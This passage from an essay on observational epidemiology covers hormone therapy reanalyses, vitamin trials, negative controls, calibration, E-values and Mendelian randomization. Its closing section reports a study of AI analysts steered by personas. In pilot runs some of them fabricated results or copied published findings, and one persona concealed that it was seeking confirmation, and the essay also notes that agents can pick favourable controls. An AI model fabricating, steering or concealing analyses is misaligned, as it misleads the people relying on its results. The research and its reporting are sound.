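| All women, first two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) |
| All women, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) |
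| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.54 (0.19 to 1.51) |
| More than 10 years after menopause | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.84) |

The apparent benefit for the whole group disappeared, and an early harm emerged that the original analysis had hidden. Two differences between the nurses and the trial's participants explained much of the remaining gap in results. Nurses tended to start hormones around menopause, whereas two-thirds of the women in the WHI were over 60. The nurses were also followed for longer, so the early years of harm made up a smaller share of their follow-up. Hernán and colleagues separated the nurses by time since menopause and found hazard ratios of 0.84 for the more recent group and 1.12 for the others. In the WHI trial, the hazard ratio was 0.89 for women within ten years of menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it and 1.71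 for those twenty or more years past it. Both studies found lower hazard ratios for women closer to menopause, and the numbers are close for the group that most resembled the nurses.

The reanalysis deserves less confidence than its reputation suggests. The interval for the first two years runs from a slight benefit to more than a doubling of risk, so on its own it couldn't have established that hormones were harmful. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's result when they designed the analysis. Even without any dishonesty, they had less reason to look for a flaw after getting 0.96 than they would have had after getting 0.60. The coauthors also disagreed about what they had found. Hernán recalls that they negotiated the wording for years, that one of them withdrew his name after the journal had accepted the paper, and that some of the others published critical commentaries on it.

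### Whether healthier users explain the gap

The usual explanation for this episode has some support, but several results don't fit it. According to this explanation, women who took hormones were richer, thinner and more careful about their health, and researchers mistook their good health for an effect of the drug.

Adjusting for more than age had little effect. Grodstein and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.54 after adjusting for age alone, 0.61 after adding weight, smoking, blood pressure and other risk factors, and 0.64 after also adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise. Their conclusion that lifestyle probably didn't explain the result goes too far, since the nurses may have differed in ways that no questionnaire recorded. But an unrecorded difference would have to be much more important than all of the recorded ones to explain the result.

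The usual explanation, that healthier women chose hormones, fits the stroke results less well, because healthier women should have fewer strokes as well as fewer heart attacks. Nurses taking estrogen plus progestin had 1.45 times the stroke risk of never-users, close to the 1.41 found in the WHI trial. The study used the same women, questionnaires and adjustments for both outcomes, but only its stroke estimate agreed with the trial. A flaw in the timing could produce this pattern if the hormones harm the heart mainly in the first year but raise the risk of stroke for as long as women take them.

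The redesign itself is the best evidence that confounding by healthy habits was not the main source of the error. Hernán and colleagues had no better record of who was health-conscious than the original investigators, so their redesign would not have removed that confounding. Yet their estimate for the combined pill was 0.96, compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. Some confounding may remain, since 0.96 is still below the trial's 1.24, but the intervals overlap and the difference could be due to chance.

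Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, had a cleaner comparison because the WHI had also followed women who chose whether to take hormones, recruited at the same clinics and over the same years as the women in the trial. They compared 53,054 of these women, a third of whom were taking estrogen plus progestin when they joined, with the 16,608 in the trial. After adjustment for age, the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. After further adjustment for other confounders and for how long each woman had been taking hormones, the two sets of estimates were similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

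The WHI's observational data were confounded, and the timing of use mattered too. The remaining gap for stroke is a problem for the argument from the nurses' strokes, because self-selected users in the WHI cohort did seem to have a lower stroke risk than expected from the trial. The evidence fits a mixture of confounding and timing, with timing explaining more of the nurses' results for heart disease.

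### The timing hypothesis and the FDA's label change

Women who started hormones soon after menopause did better in both the reanalysis and the trial. According to the timing hypothesis, this is because estrogen protects healthy arteries and harms diseased ones. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) notes that the idea grew out of subgroup analyses of the WHI, so it has the weakness of any idea found in data after the fact. In the 2008 reanalysis, the difference between recent and later starters had a p-value of 0.08 when women were kept in their original groups and 0.01 after adjustment for adherence. In the adherence-adjusted analysis, the interval for recent starters ran from 0.19 to 1.51, which is compatible with a large benefit or a sizable harm.

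Jacques Rossouw, a WHI investigator, thinks the hypothesis can't be settled. A trial would have to enroll healthy women around 50 and wait decades for enough heart attacks, and observational studies of long-term users have the same problems as the studies behind the original claim. Rossouw's commentary appears in *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025), a page on the study's website. It adds that the WHI trials included 8,833 women aged 50 to 59, among whom hormones didn't raise the overall risk of cardiovascular disease. That is reassuring for a woman with hot flashes, but it doesn't show that hormones protect the heart.

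A newer observational study used the redesign from the start. In *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) emulated 138 trials, one for each month from July 2007 to December 2018, using the records of 919,614 Swedish women aged 50 to 58 who hadn't taken hormones in the previous two years. Over the next two years, women who started oral estrogen plus progestin had 1.21 times the rate of ischemic heart disease (1.00 to 1.46) of women who didn't start. These women were the right age for early treatment, but any protection it gives the heart didn't appear within two years. The estimate is imprecise, and Johansson and colleagues adjusted for education, region and existing medicines but not for smoking or weight.

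In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove most of the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label, from more than 20 hormone products. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026, by which time 29 companies had submitted changes. The revised boxes omit the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, but the original language remains further down the label. Products containing estrogen keep a boxed warning that women with a uterus should also take progestin.

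The FDA gave two main reasons. It said randomized studies show fewer fractures and deaths among women who start hormone therapy within ten years of menopause, generally before 60. It also said few women who could benefit were using the drugs, about 2 million in 2020 out of some 41 million in the relevant age group. Doctors had told the agency that the warning frightened patients. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, described a patient who became scared when she read the label after he had counseled her for half an hour.

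The fracture claim is well supported, but the claim about deaths is weaker. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-term All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality* (Manson, Aragaki and colleagues, 2017) followed the women from both WHI trials for 18 years and reported a hazard ratio for death from any cause of 0.99 (0.94 to 1.03). Women in their fifties did better than women in their seventies, most clearly while they were taking the pills, but this is again a subgroup result. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the announcement, went further than the agency's press release and told reporters that hormone therapy reduces heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. JoAnn Manson, who has worked on both the nurses' study and the WHI, said the evidence for such benefits was not "as conclusive or definitive" as he suggested. She still welcomed the removal of the warning because it might lead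 doctors to consider each woman's age and health.

Others objected partly to the procedure. The FDA did not convene a standing advisory committee. Makary had invited about a dozen doctors and researchers to a meeting in July 2025. Most of them already favored hormone therapy, and many prescribed the drugs or consulted for their makers. Perrone reported that Makary, when asked why there was no formal panel, called such meetings "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive." In a February 2026 JAMA commentary, *Menopausal Hormone Labels Should Rely on Evidence, Not Opinion*, former members of the WHI's safety board called for a transparent advisory panel.

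The WHI took no position on the boxed warning. It insisted that no similarly large trial since its own had changed the balance of risks and benefits for oral hormones, and that nobody should take them to prevent chronic disease. It also conceded that it had never tested patches or vaginal creams, which is the strongest point in favor of the FDA's change. The old label extended results from one kind of pill to products that deliver much less hormone to the bloodstream. No large trial has established that those products are safe, either, so an accurate label for them would say that the evidence is missing.

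The two sides nearly agree on using hormones to treat symptoms. The medical guidelines generally recommend them for a limited time in younger women without complicating risks, and the new labels mostly match the guidelines. The two sides disagree mainly about whether women should take hormones to live longer or avoid heart disease. The case for doing so rests on subgroups and observational data, as it did in 1991.

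### What a reviewer could have caught in 1991

An AI analyst asked to compare current hormone users with never-users in the nurses' questionnaires would have reproduced the relative risk of 0.56 with correct code and no discarded runs, so its log would have shown no problem.

Correcting for the number of hypotheses tested would have done little to catch this error. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations in the abstracts of papers from the Nurses' Health Study between 1978 and 2012. A Bonferroni correction for that many requires a p-value below 0.000025. The 1991 result misses that threshold, since the interval around 0.56 implies a p-value of about 0.001. But the larger 2000 result passes, with a p-value below one in a billion, because more data lowered the p-value without correcting the error.

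Replication would have been misleading too. Most other cohort studies had results similar to those of the nurses' study, but they also compared people already on the drug with people who weren't. The Framingham result was different, and a reviewer might have asked why, though a single contrary report is easy to dismiss.

Adjustment, restriction and the biology all gave false reassurance. Restricting the analysis to women who saw their doctors regularly, or who had no risk factors, addressed differences between women who took hormones and women who didn't, but it didn't change when follow-up began. The result therefore came out the same each time, and the investigators took that consistency as evidence that it was sound.

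A reviewer in 1991 could have caught the problem by writing down the trial. The treatment column would have listed "start estrogen", while the data column would have listed "was taking estrogen at the last questionnaire". The reviewer would then have asked for results by time since starting. Stampfer and colleagues did report that duration of use made no difference. That should have seemed odd, because the drug's supposed benefit came partly from its effect on cholesterol, which takes time to reduce heart disease. The designers of HERS assumed that half of the benefit would appear only after two years. The pattern was stranger by 2000, when the relative risk was 0.40 for women with less than a year of recorded use and 0.74 for those with ten years or more. The protection seemed strongest before the drug had much time to act.

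That 0.40 came from nine heart attacks among new users, who would have had about 22 at the never-users' rate. If the two-year rule had moved a dozen of the new users' early heart attacks into the never-users' 662 cases, the shift would have gone unnoticed there and been enough to produce most of the apparent benefit.

Even so, a reviewer in 1991 could not have used the redesign to show that hormones cause heart attacks. The study had too few women who had just started taking them, and even the 2008 analysis, with many more years of data, left the early harm uncertain. The redesign would have justified a narrower conclusion, that the nurses' data did not show what happens to a healthy woman who begins taking estrogen, even though doctors were using the data to decide whether such women should begin.

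## Looking for confounding that adjustment has missed: the vitamin studies

Redesigning the hormone analysis helped because much of its error came from when follow-up began. Moving the start of follow-up would not have fixed the vitamin studies, because people with high vitamin levels lived differently from people with low ones, partly in ways that no questionnaire recorded.

Vitamin C is the clearest case. In *Relation between plasma ascorbic acid and mortality in men and women*, Khaw, Bingham and colleagues (2001) measured vitamin C in the blood of 19,496 people from Norfolk, England, in the European cohort EPIC, and counted deaths over about four years. The fifth of participants with the highest levels had about half the death rate of the fifth with the lowest. Mortality was about 20% lower for every extra 20 micromoles per liter, which Khaw and colleagues equated with roughly one more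 serving of fruit or vegetables a day. They adjusted for age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and supplement use.

*MRC/BHF Heart Protection Study of antioxidant vitamin supplementation* (2002) reports the matching trial. In it, 20,536 British adults with arterial disease or diabetes received either vitamin C, vitamin E and beta-carotene or a placebo every day for five years. In the vitamin group, 1,446 people died, compared with 1,389 in the placebo group. The combined totals of heart attacks and coronary deaths were also nearly equal, with 1,063 in the vitamin group and 1,047 in the placebo group.

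The top and bottom fifths of a cohort may differ by more vitamin C than a pill supplies, so it is a little unfair to compare the difference in deaths between them with a trial's result. *Observational versus randomised trial evidence* (2004), a reply to critics by Lawlor, Davey Smith and colleagues, compares the two studies at the same difference in blood vitamin C, 15.7 micromoles per liter. The Norfolk data predict about 16% fewer deaths for that difference, but the trial had 4% more, with an interval from 3% fewer to 11% more.

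Beta-carotene, a plant pigment that the body turns into vitamin A, did worse. In the cohorts that *Carotenoids and the risk of developing lung cancer* (2008) pooled, people who ate a lot of carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene, had less lung cancer. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports the first large test, the Finnish ATBC trial of 29,133 male smokers. Those who took beta-carotene had more lung cancer and 8% higher mortality from all causes. An American trial, CARET, tested beta-carotene with vitamin A in 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer because of smoking or asbestos. Its investigators stopped it early, and *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* calls the results highly consistent with the Finnish ones.

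The observational claim for vitamin E came from the same nurses as the hormone claim. Stampfer and colleagues reported in 1993 that the fifth of nurses who got the most vitamin E had a third less major heart disease than the fifth who got the least. The HOPE trial then gave vitamin E or a placebo to 9,541 people at high risk of heart disease. The SELECT trial tested whether vitamin E prevents prostate cancer in 35,533 men, mainly because the men taking it in the ATBC trial had developed fewer prostate cancers. For vitamin D, Framingham researchers had found more heart disease and strokes in people with low levels. The VITAL trial gave 25,871 Americans either 2,000 units of vitamin D a day or a placebo.

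| Vitamin and outcome | Earlier estimate, high versus low | Trial | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-carotene, lung cancer | 0.79 (0.71 to 0.87), for all carotenoids in the diet | ATBC | 1.18 (1.03 to 1.36) |
| | | CARET | 1.28 (1.04 to 1.57) |
| Vitamin C, death from any cause | About 0.5 (p < 0.0001) | Heart Protection Study | 1.04 (0.97 to 1.11) |
| Vitamin E, heart disease | 0.66 (0.50 to 0.87) | HOPE | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) |
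| Vitamin E, prostate cancer | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88), from ATBC | SELECT | 1.17 (1.00 to 1.36, a 99% interval) |
| Vitamin D, heart disease and stroke | 0.62 (0.42 to 0.90) | VITAL | 0.97 (0.85 to 1.12) |

The earlier estimate in the prostate row came from a randomized trial, so the row doesn't illustrate confounding. Prostate cancer was one of several outcomes that the Finnish investigators examined, and a surprising secondary result like this one is still open to doubts about multiple testing.

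The beta-carotene row also slightly overstates the trials' advantage over observational studies. *Dietary carotenoids and risk of lung cancer in a pooled analysis* combined seven cohorts with 399,765 people, adjusted for smoking history, and found a relative risk of 0.98 for beta-carotene itself. So good observational data would not have led researchers to expect either a benefit or the harm that the trials found.

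### Social position and the arithmetic of weak confounders

Lawlor and colleagues argued in *Those confounded vitamins* (2004) that vitamin levels follow social position over a lifetime. In a cohort of older British women, those who had been poor as children or as adults had lower levels of vitamins C and E.

Talwar, McConnachie and colleagues (2010), in *Which Circulating Antioxidant Vitamins Are Confounded by Socioeconomic Deprivation?*, looked for the same pattern in 2,338 adults whose parents came from two towns near Glasgow. People in overcrowded homes had between 19% and 39% less vitamin C and carotenoids in their blood, even after adjustment for diet, exercise, weight and supplements. Only 72 people lived in such homes, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but other signs of deprivation were also linked to lower levels. The pattern was weaker for childhood deprivation,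 and vitamins A and E did not follow it. Vitamin A was higher in heavy drinkers and vitamin E in people with large waists, so we can't assume that a confounder that explains one vitamin's apparent benefit also explains another's.

Khaw and colleagues did not adjust for social position. They replied to Lawlor's group that the link between vitamin C and heart disease was too strong for such confounders to explain, since each had only a weak effect. This reasoning is wrong because weak effects multiply. Ten independent confounders that each make heart disease 5% less common among people with high vitamin C would together make it 40% less common, since 0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60. Lawlor and colleagues did this calculation with real risk factors from their cohort, comparing the top and bottom quarters for vitamin C, and also got 0.60. They assumed that the effects multiply. If the calculation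 counts the overlap between factors such as poverty and smoking twice, the true figure would be nearer 1.

Adjusting for social position doesn't necessarily remove the confounding. When the Norfolk researchers later studied strokes, they adjusted for social class, exercise and alcohol as well, and the top quarter for vitamin C still had 42% fewer strokes than the bottom quarter. But in the Heart Protection Study, the vitamin group had 511 strokes and the placebo group had 518. A single record of social class in late middle age captures little about childhood conditions, such as growing up in a cold house.

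### Whether the trials tested the wrong thing

Defenders of the vitamins reply that the cohorts compared people with decades of good or bad diets, while the trials gave large doses of isolated compounds for about five years to people who mostly had enough of them already. *On the effect of vitamin C intake on human health* describes design faults in both kinds of vitamin C study and adds that well-designed observational studies have not systematically overestimated treatment effects.

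The Finnish trial raised the men's beta-carotene far above anything a diet could produce, so its result is no reason to avoid carrots. Vitamins can also help people who lack them. In a trial of nearly 30,000 adults in Linxian, a poor and badly nourished part of China, there were 9% fewer deaths among those who took beta-carotene, vitamin E and selenium (relative risk 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.99). The arm that included vitamin C showed no benefit.

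But the reply is not a good defense of the original claims. In Norfolk, mortality fell as vitamin C rose, across the whole range, so if vitamin C was the cause, even people who already had enough should have gained from more. According to the University of Bristol, where Lawlor worked, the pills in the trials produced blood levels similar to those that had looked protective. And in the nurses' study, the benefit of vitamin E was clearest among women who had taken supplements for more than two years (0.59, 0.38 to 0.91), and the patients in HOPE also took pills.

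Khaw and colleagues retreated further, saying that vitamin C was only ever a marker for fruit. Lawlor and colleagues worked out how large fruit's effect would then have to be. Blood vitamin C is a poor measure of how much fruit someone eats, with a correlation of only about 0.2, so if fruit explains the association, its effect must be much larger than vitamin C's appears to be. One extra serving a day would have to cut deaths from heart disease by between 69% and 94%, which is more than people could achieve by avoiding all the major known risk factors. Fruit may well be good for the heart, but its effect can't be that large.

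The objection still applies to people with a real deficiency, because most of these trials enrolled few of them. For vitamin D, that gap in the evidence was large enough that researchers tried to fill it with genetic studies.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an exposure that doesn't cause the outcome under study, or an outcome that the exposure under study doesn't cause. It should have the same likely confounders as the exposure or outcome it replaces. The analyst makes the substitution and runs the same analysis. If an effect appears, the method is producing false effects.

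The best-known example concerns influenza vaccine. Cohort studies suggested that vaccination prevented about half of all winter deaths in older people, although influenza causes only a small share of them. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over in a health plan in the Seattle area. During the influenza season, the risk of death among vaccinated people was 0.56 times that among unvaccinated people. It was 0.39 times before the season, when there was almost no influenza to prevent, and 0.74 times after it. People close to death tend not to get vaccinated, so the unvaccinated group included more of them, especially in the first weeks. Adjusting for the diagnoses in the patients' records moved the estimates further from 1.

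This shows that the comparison couldn't measure whether the vaccine works, not that the vaccine fails. Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias was fading as the sickest people died.

For vitamin C, Lawlor and colleagues proposed violent and accidental deaths as the negative control. Vitamins don't prevent car crashes, so a lower rate of such deaths in people with high vitamin C would point to confounding, as it had for hormone therapy. They said the Norfolk team had not responded to the suggestion. Four years of follow-up would probably have yielded fewer than fifty such deaths, too few to detect anything but a large difference. A negative control needs enough events to be informative, and a wide confidence interval around 1 does not rule out confounding.

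A looser version of the test is to check whether the exposure is associated with many different diseases. Myint and colleagues found that people in the top quarter for vitamin C in Norfolk also had 43% less lung cancer (0.57, 0.41 to 0.81), and reported similar results for other respiratory diseases. One nutrient may protect against heart disease, stroke and lung cancer by about the same amount, but not smoking, or having smoked less, certainly protects against all three. Lung cancer is a weak control, though, because whether vitamin C prevents it is open to argument, and somebody who believes it does won't accept the test.

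A control that passes can still mislead if it doesn't share the confounder that the reviewer is worried about. For example, accidental deaths might be equally common at all levels of vitamin C even though heavy smoking distorted the result for heart disease.

An AI analyst can run negative controls by default, since each one changes only one variable in the code. Choosing the controls needs more care, because an agent that picks them after seeing the results can try several and keep the ones that pass. The list should be logged before the main analysis runs, and someone who knows the disease should confirm that each control has no effect. Using a separate agent told to refute the claim, as Fa and Culjak propose, would be a sensible way to find candidates.

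### Calibrating a method on many controls

With enough negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large a method's errors usually are and add that to the margin of error. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed this technique, called empirical calibration, for the drug-safety studies that became part of OHDSI's work. The analyst picks perhaps fifty exposures that don't cause the outcome, runs the same analysis on each, and fits a bell curve to the estimates, allowing for the chance error in each one. The spread of that curve is an estimate of the systematic error.

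Suppose a method's systematic error has a standard deviation of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, which is good by the standards of the field. In about two out of three studies of drugs with no effect, bias alone would then leave the relative risk between 0.90 and 1.11. Suppose too that the study is very large, so that its standard error, which measures chance alone, is only 0.02. An ordinary test calls a result significant when the logarithm of the relative risk is more than 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.039 from zero, meaning a relative risk below 0.96 or above 1.04. But the estimates for drugs with no effect have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.02²) = 0.102. The cutoff is only 0.38 of those standard deviations from the center, and 70% of a bell curve is further out, so the test will give a significant result for 70% of these drugs instead of 5%.

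The next table repeats the calculation for studies of different sizes. For each standard error, it also shows how many outcome events would produce it if the events were split evenly between two groups of equal size.

| Outcome events | Standard error | Harmless drugs that test "significant" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 70% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 85% |

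More data therefore makes a false claim look more certain, and AI analysts usually work with the large databases at the bottom of this table. A relative risk of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.02 has an ordinary p-value of about one in seven million. After calibration, the p-value is 0.30, and the relative risk would have to be below 0.82 or above 1.22 to be significant.

Schuemie and colleagues (2014) re-created three published drug-safety studies and ran the same designs on drugs that nobody believed caused the outcome. They used the results to correct p-values in the literature, and estimated that at least 54% of findings with p-values below 0.05 would no longer be statistically significant.

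Calibration assumes that the error in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the errors in the controls. If confounding is mild in most of the controls but severe in the question of interest, as in a study of diet and lung cancer, the calibrated p-value will still be too small. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) also showed that calibration can miss many real effects, and thought it was too early to use it routinely. That loss seems acceptable when reviewing claims made by AI, since small effects in biased data aren't worth much.

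Calibration is the check in this section best suited to automation. Free software does the arithmetic, and an agent can run fifty extra analyses with very little effort. A data holder could supply one approved list of controls for everyone who uses its records, so analysts would not choose their own.

### The E-value

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, is how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be tied to both the exposure and the outcome to explain a result away completely. For a relative risk above 1:

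E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. The nurses' estimate for vitamin E was 0.66, and 1/0.66 is 1.515, so the E-value is 1.515 + √(1.515 × 0.515), or 2.40. To explain away the whole estimate, a single confounder would have to be about 2.4 times as common among women who got little vitamin E and also multiply the risk of heart disease by 2.4, beyond everything the analysts had adjusted for. The end of the interval nearest 1 was 0.87, which gives an E-value of 1.56. A confounder of that strength could make the result compatible with no effect.

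An E-value of 2.40 might have reassured a reviewer in 1993, since few unrecorded habits are that strongly associated with both vitamin use and heart disease. The HOPE trial then found a relative risk of 1.05. Lawlor and colleagues' arithmetic helps explain the difference. An association of 0.60 has an E-value of 2.72 for a single confounder, but ten independent confounders could explain it away with strengths of only 1.29 each, and poverty could easily produce that many.

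The confounder's links to diet and to cancer needn't be equally strong. The 0.79 for carotenoids and lung cancer has an E-value of 1.85. But if heavy smokers have four times the lung cancer risk of light smokers, and the analysis counts both as "current smokers", heavy smoking could produce the whole result by being only about 1.4 times as common among people who eat few carotenoids as among those who eat many.

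The formula also doesn't account for faults other than confounding. In the immortal-time example, a drug that did nothing seemed to prevent more than 60% of deaths, and its E-value is 4.7.

An AI analyst can easily print an E-value beside every estimate. But the formula uses only the relative risk, so the E-value adds no new information about the data. A better default would be to also print how strongly the strongest recorded confounder, usually smoking or age, is associated with the exposure and with the outcome. Readers could then judge whether an unrecorded confounder could plausibly be as strong.

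### Genes as a natural trial

Mendelian randomization studies genetic variants that affect the exposure instead of studying the exposure directly. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a variant that slightly raises vitamin D for life works like a small random assignment at conception. A poor childhood can't change which variant a person has. The analyst divides the variant's association with the outcome by its association with the vitamin. If carriers have 5 nanomoles per liter more vitamin D and 1% lower odds of dying, each 10 nanomoles per liter corresponds to about 2% lower odds.

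The result is causal only if three assumptions hold. The variants must change the exposure. They must not be associated with other causes of the disease, as they would be if the variant and heart disease were both more common in one ancestry group. And they must affect the disease only through the exposure. The data can partly test these assumptions but never prove them, and the last is the most troublesome because many genes have several effects.

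For vitamin C, the genetic evidence agrees with the trials. In *Variation in the SLC23A1 gene does not influence cardiometabolic outcomes to the extent expected*, Wade, Forouhi and colleagues (2014) studied a gene variant that affects blood levels of vitamin C and found that the variant's effects on these outcomes were smaller than the cohort studies would predict.

By 2014, researchers had linked vitamin D to 137 outcomes. Trials had tested ten of these and agreed with the observational studies on only one, birth weight. There was still hope that vitamin D would help people with a deficiency, and a 2021 paper seemed to support it. *Estimating dose-response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease, stroke* (2021) used genetic data from 386,406 people and found no effect in the population overall. Among people below 25 nanomoles per liter, however, each genetically predicted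 rise of 10 nanomoles per liter went with 31% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.69, 0.59 to 0.80). The abstract described this as evidence of a causal relationship.

The result came from how the analysis sorted people into groups by vitamin D level. Sorting by the measured level would put carriers and non-carriers with the same natural level into different groups, so the researchers first subtracted the average genetic contribution. Suppose that contribution is 10, and the lowest group takes non-carriers who measure below 25 and carriers who measure below 35. If the variants add 10 in everybody, these carriers and non-carriers are comparable. But if the variants add only 2 in people with little vitamin D, a carrier who measures 34 would have had 32 without them, and as a non-carrier would have been in a higher group. The lowest group then contains carriers who get more sun and are healthier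 than the non-carriers in it. The sorting has reintroduced the confounding that using genes was supposed to remove. Because these carriers die less often, vitamin D appears to prevent deaths.

The variants' effect on vitamin D did vary in this way: it was five times as large in the highest tenth of people as in the lowest in UK Biobank, and nearly ten times as large in the Danish data. The journal retracted the paper, and Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2023) published a corrected version with "revised" added to the title. The new method ranks people by vitamin D level within small sets that have similar genetic scores, then forms the lowest group from the lowest person in every set, so that each group has the same mix of genes. With this method, the effect in deficient people disappeared. Overall, the odds ratio for death was 0.99 (0.95 to 1.02) for every 10 nanomoles.

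That interval is for a smaller increase in vitamin D than a daily pill like VITAL's produces. The pill raises vitamin D by about 30 nanomoles per liter, and for an increase that large the interval widens to about 0.86 to 1.06, not much narrower than the trial's own. The evidence is also weakest for deficient people, because the variants barely change their levels. The study included only people of European ancestry, and Sofianopoulou and colleagues say that people with dark skin, who tend to have less vitamin D, need separate study. A large benefit for deficient people now seems unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

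An AI analyst can run Mendelian randomization in minutes, using software and public summary data, if someone has published genetic variants for the exposure. Many exposures have no such variants, and NHANES-style surveys often lack usable genetic data. The method's speed also makes it easy to misuse. Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith warned in 2024 of a deluge of formulaic papers that use it and reach misleading conclusions.

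The checks that exposed the vitamin D error would be more useful to automate than the method itself. Davey Smith noticed that the 2021 paper had estimated fewer cardiovascular deaths with higher vitamin D in every group, but slightly more across all the groups together, which is impossible if all the estimates are causal. Other researchers found that within the groups the variants were associated with known confounders, which random inheritance should have prevented. An agent could test for both problems in every such analysis, and also test whether the variants have the same effect at all levels of the exposure. It would also need to consider which genes to use. Sofianopoulou and colleagues relied on 21 variants in four genes with a known role in vitamin D, because a longer list of 71 variants from across the genome was strongly associated with cholesterol. A program that chose variants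 by statistical strength alone would have used the longer list.

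## Re-running the analysis to see whether the result depends on the analyst

Negative controls and genetic studies help detect errors that every analysis of the same records would share. A result can also depend on who analyzed the records, because the analyst decides which people to include, how to define the outcome, what to adjust for and which model to fit. Each complete set of choices is a specification. Correcting for the number of hypotheses doesn't account for these choices, because the hypothesis stays the same while the analysis changes.

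### Many teams, one dataset

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, note that neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread. The teams differed in what they adjusted for, how they handled the grouping in the data, and which form of model they thought natural.

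The 20-to-9 split makes the disagreement look sharper than it was, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on either side of p = 0.05. The range of odds ratios is more informative, although a single weak analysis can set either end of it.

Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and again the estimates varied widely. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to these data in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* and counted only 8 of 72 teams that declared the hypothesis supported. They also found that 15 major modeling decisions explained just 2% of the variation among a single team's estimates. Someone reading a team's methods section would therefore have had little chance of guessing which way its choices had pushed its result.

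The evidence is mixed on whether human analysts find what they already believe. The original studies found little connection between analysts' beliefs and their results. A later reanalysis of the immigration data, by Borjas and Breznau, concluded that researchers' beliefs were a major driver. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the third of teams most opposed to immigration with the middle third and found average estimates of −0.013 and −0.001 standard deviations, respectively. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny, and two teams in each group declared support for the hypothesis.

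Studies like these take months or years to organize, so few claims get one. An AI analyst can repeat an analysis in under an hour.

### Nearly five thousand AI analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran the AI version on three questions. The first was the red-card question. The second, from a randomized trial, was whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer on their tasks. The third, from American election surveys, was whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that match their stated ideology more closely.

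Each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand. Without a fixed estimand, one analyst might report a difference in risk and another an odds ratio, and they would seem to disagree about the evidence. Each analyst chose how to clean the data, build the variables and model them, then judged whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Bertran and colleagues used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model worked under five sets of instructions, called personas. The neutral persona gave no hint about the answer. The skeptical one suggested that the hypothesis was probably false, and the hopeful one suggested that it was true. The confirmation-seeking persona told the analyst to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis while staying within accepted practice. The strongest persona pushed harder for support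 and told the analyst not to mention this in its report.

In pilot runs, some analysts had made up results, and others had repeated the published red-card finding without analyzing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full transcript of every run. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the percentage of runs that the auditor rejected.

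| Model | Skeptical | Neutral | Hopeful | Confirmation-seeking | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Even the runs that passed gave different results. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on how many variables the analyst adjusted for, the type of regression, the method for calculating standard errors and whether it pooled the survey years.

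The persona changed the verdict far more than a reviewer should be comfortable with. The share of analysts that declared the hypothesis supported was higher with the strongest persona than with the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points in the television question and 66 in the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't specify whether these figures include the rejected runs, but they report that the gap narrowed and did not close when they kept only the runs that passed.

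The largest shift came from the randomized trial. Randomization made the groups of tasks comparable, but the analysts still had to decide how to treat times of zero, how to model differences between programmers and what to adjust for. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift reflects the true strength of each effect. A borderline result is easier to push across a threshold, whatever the study's design.

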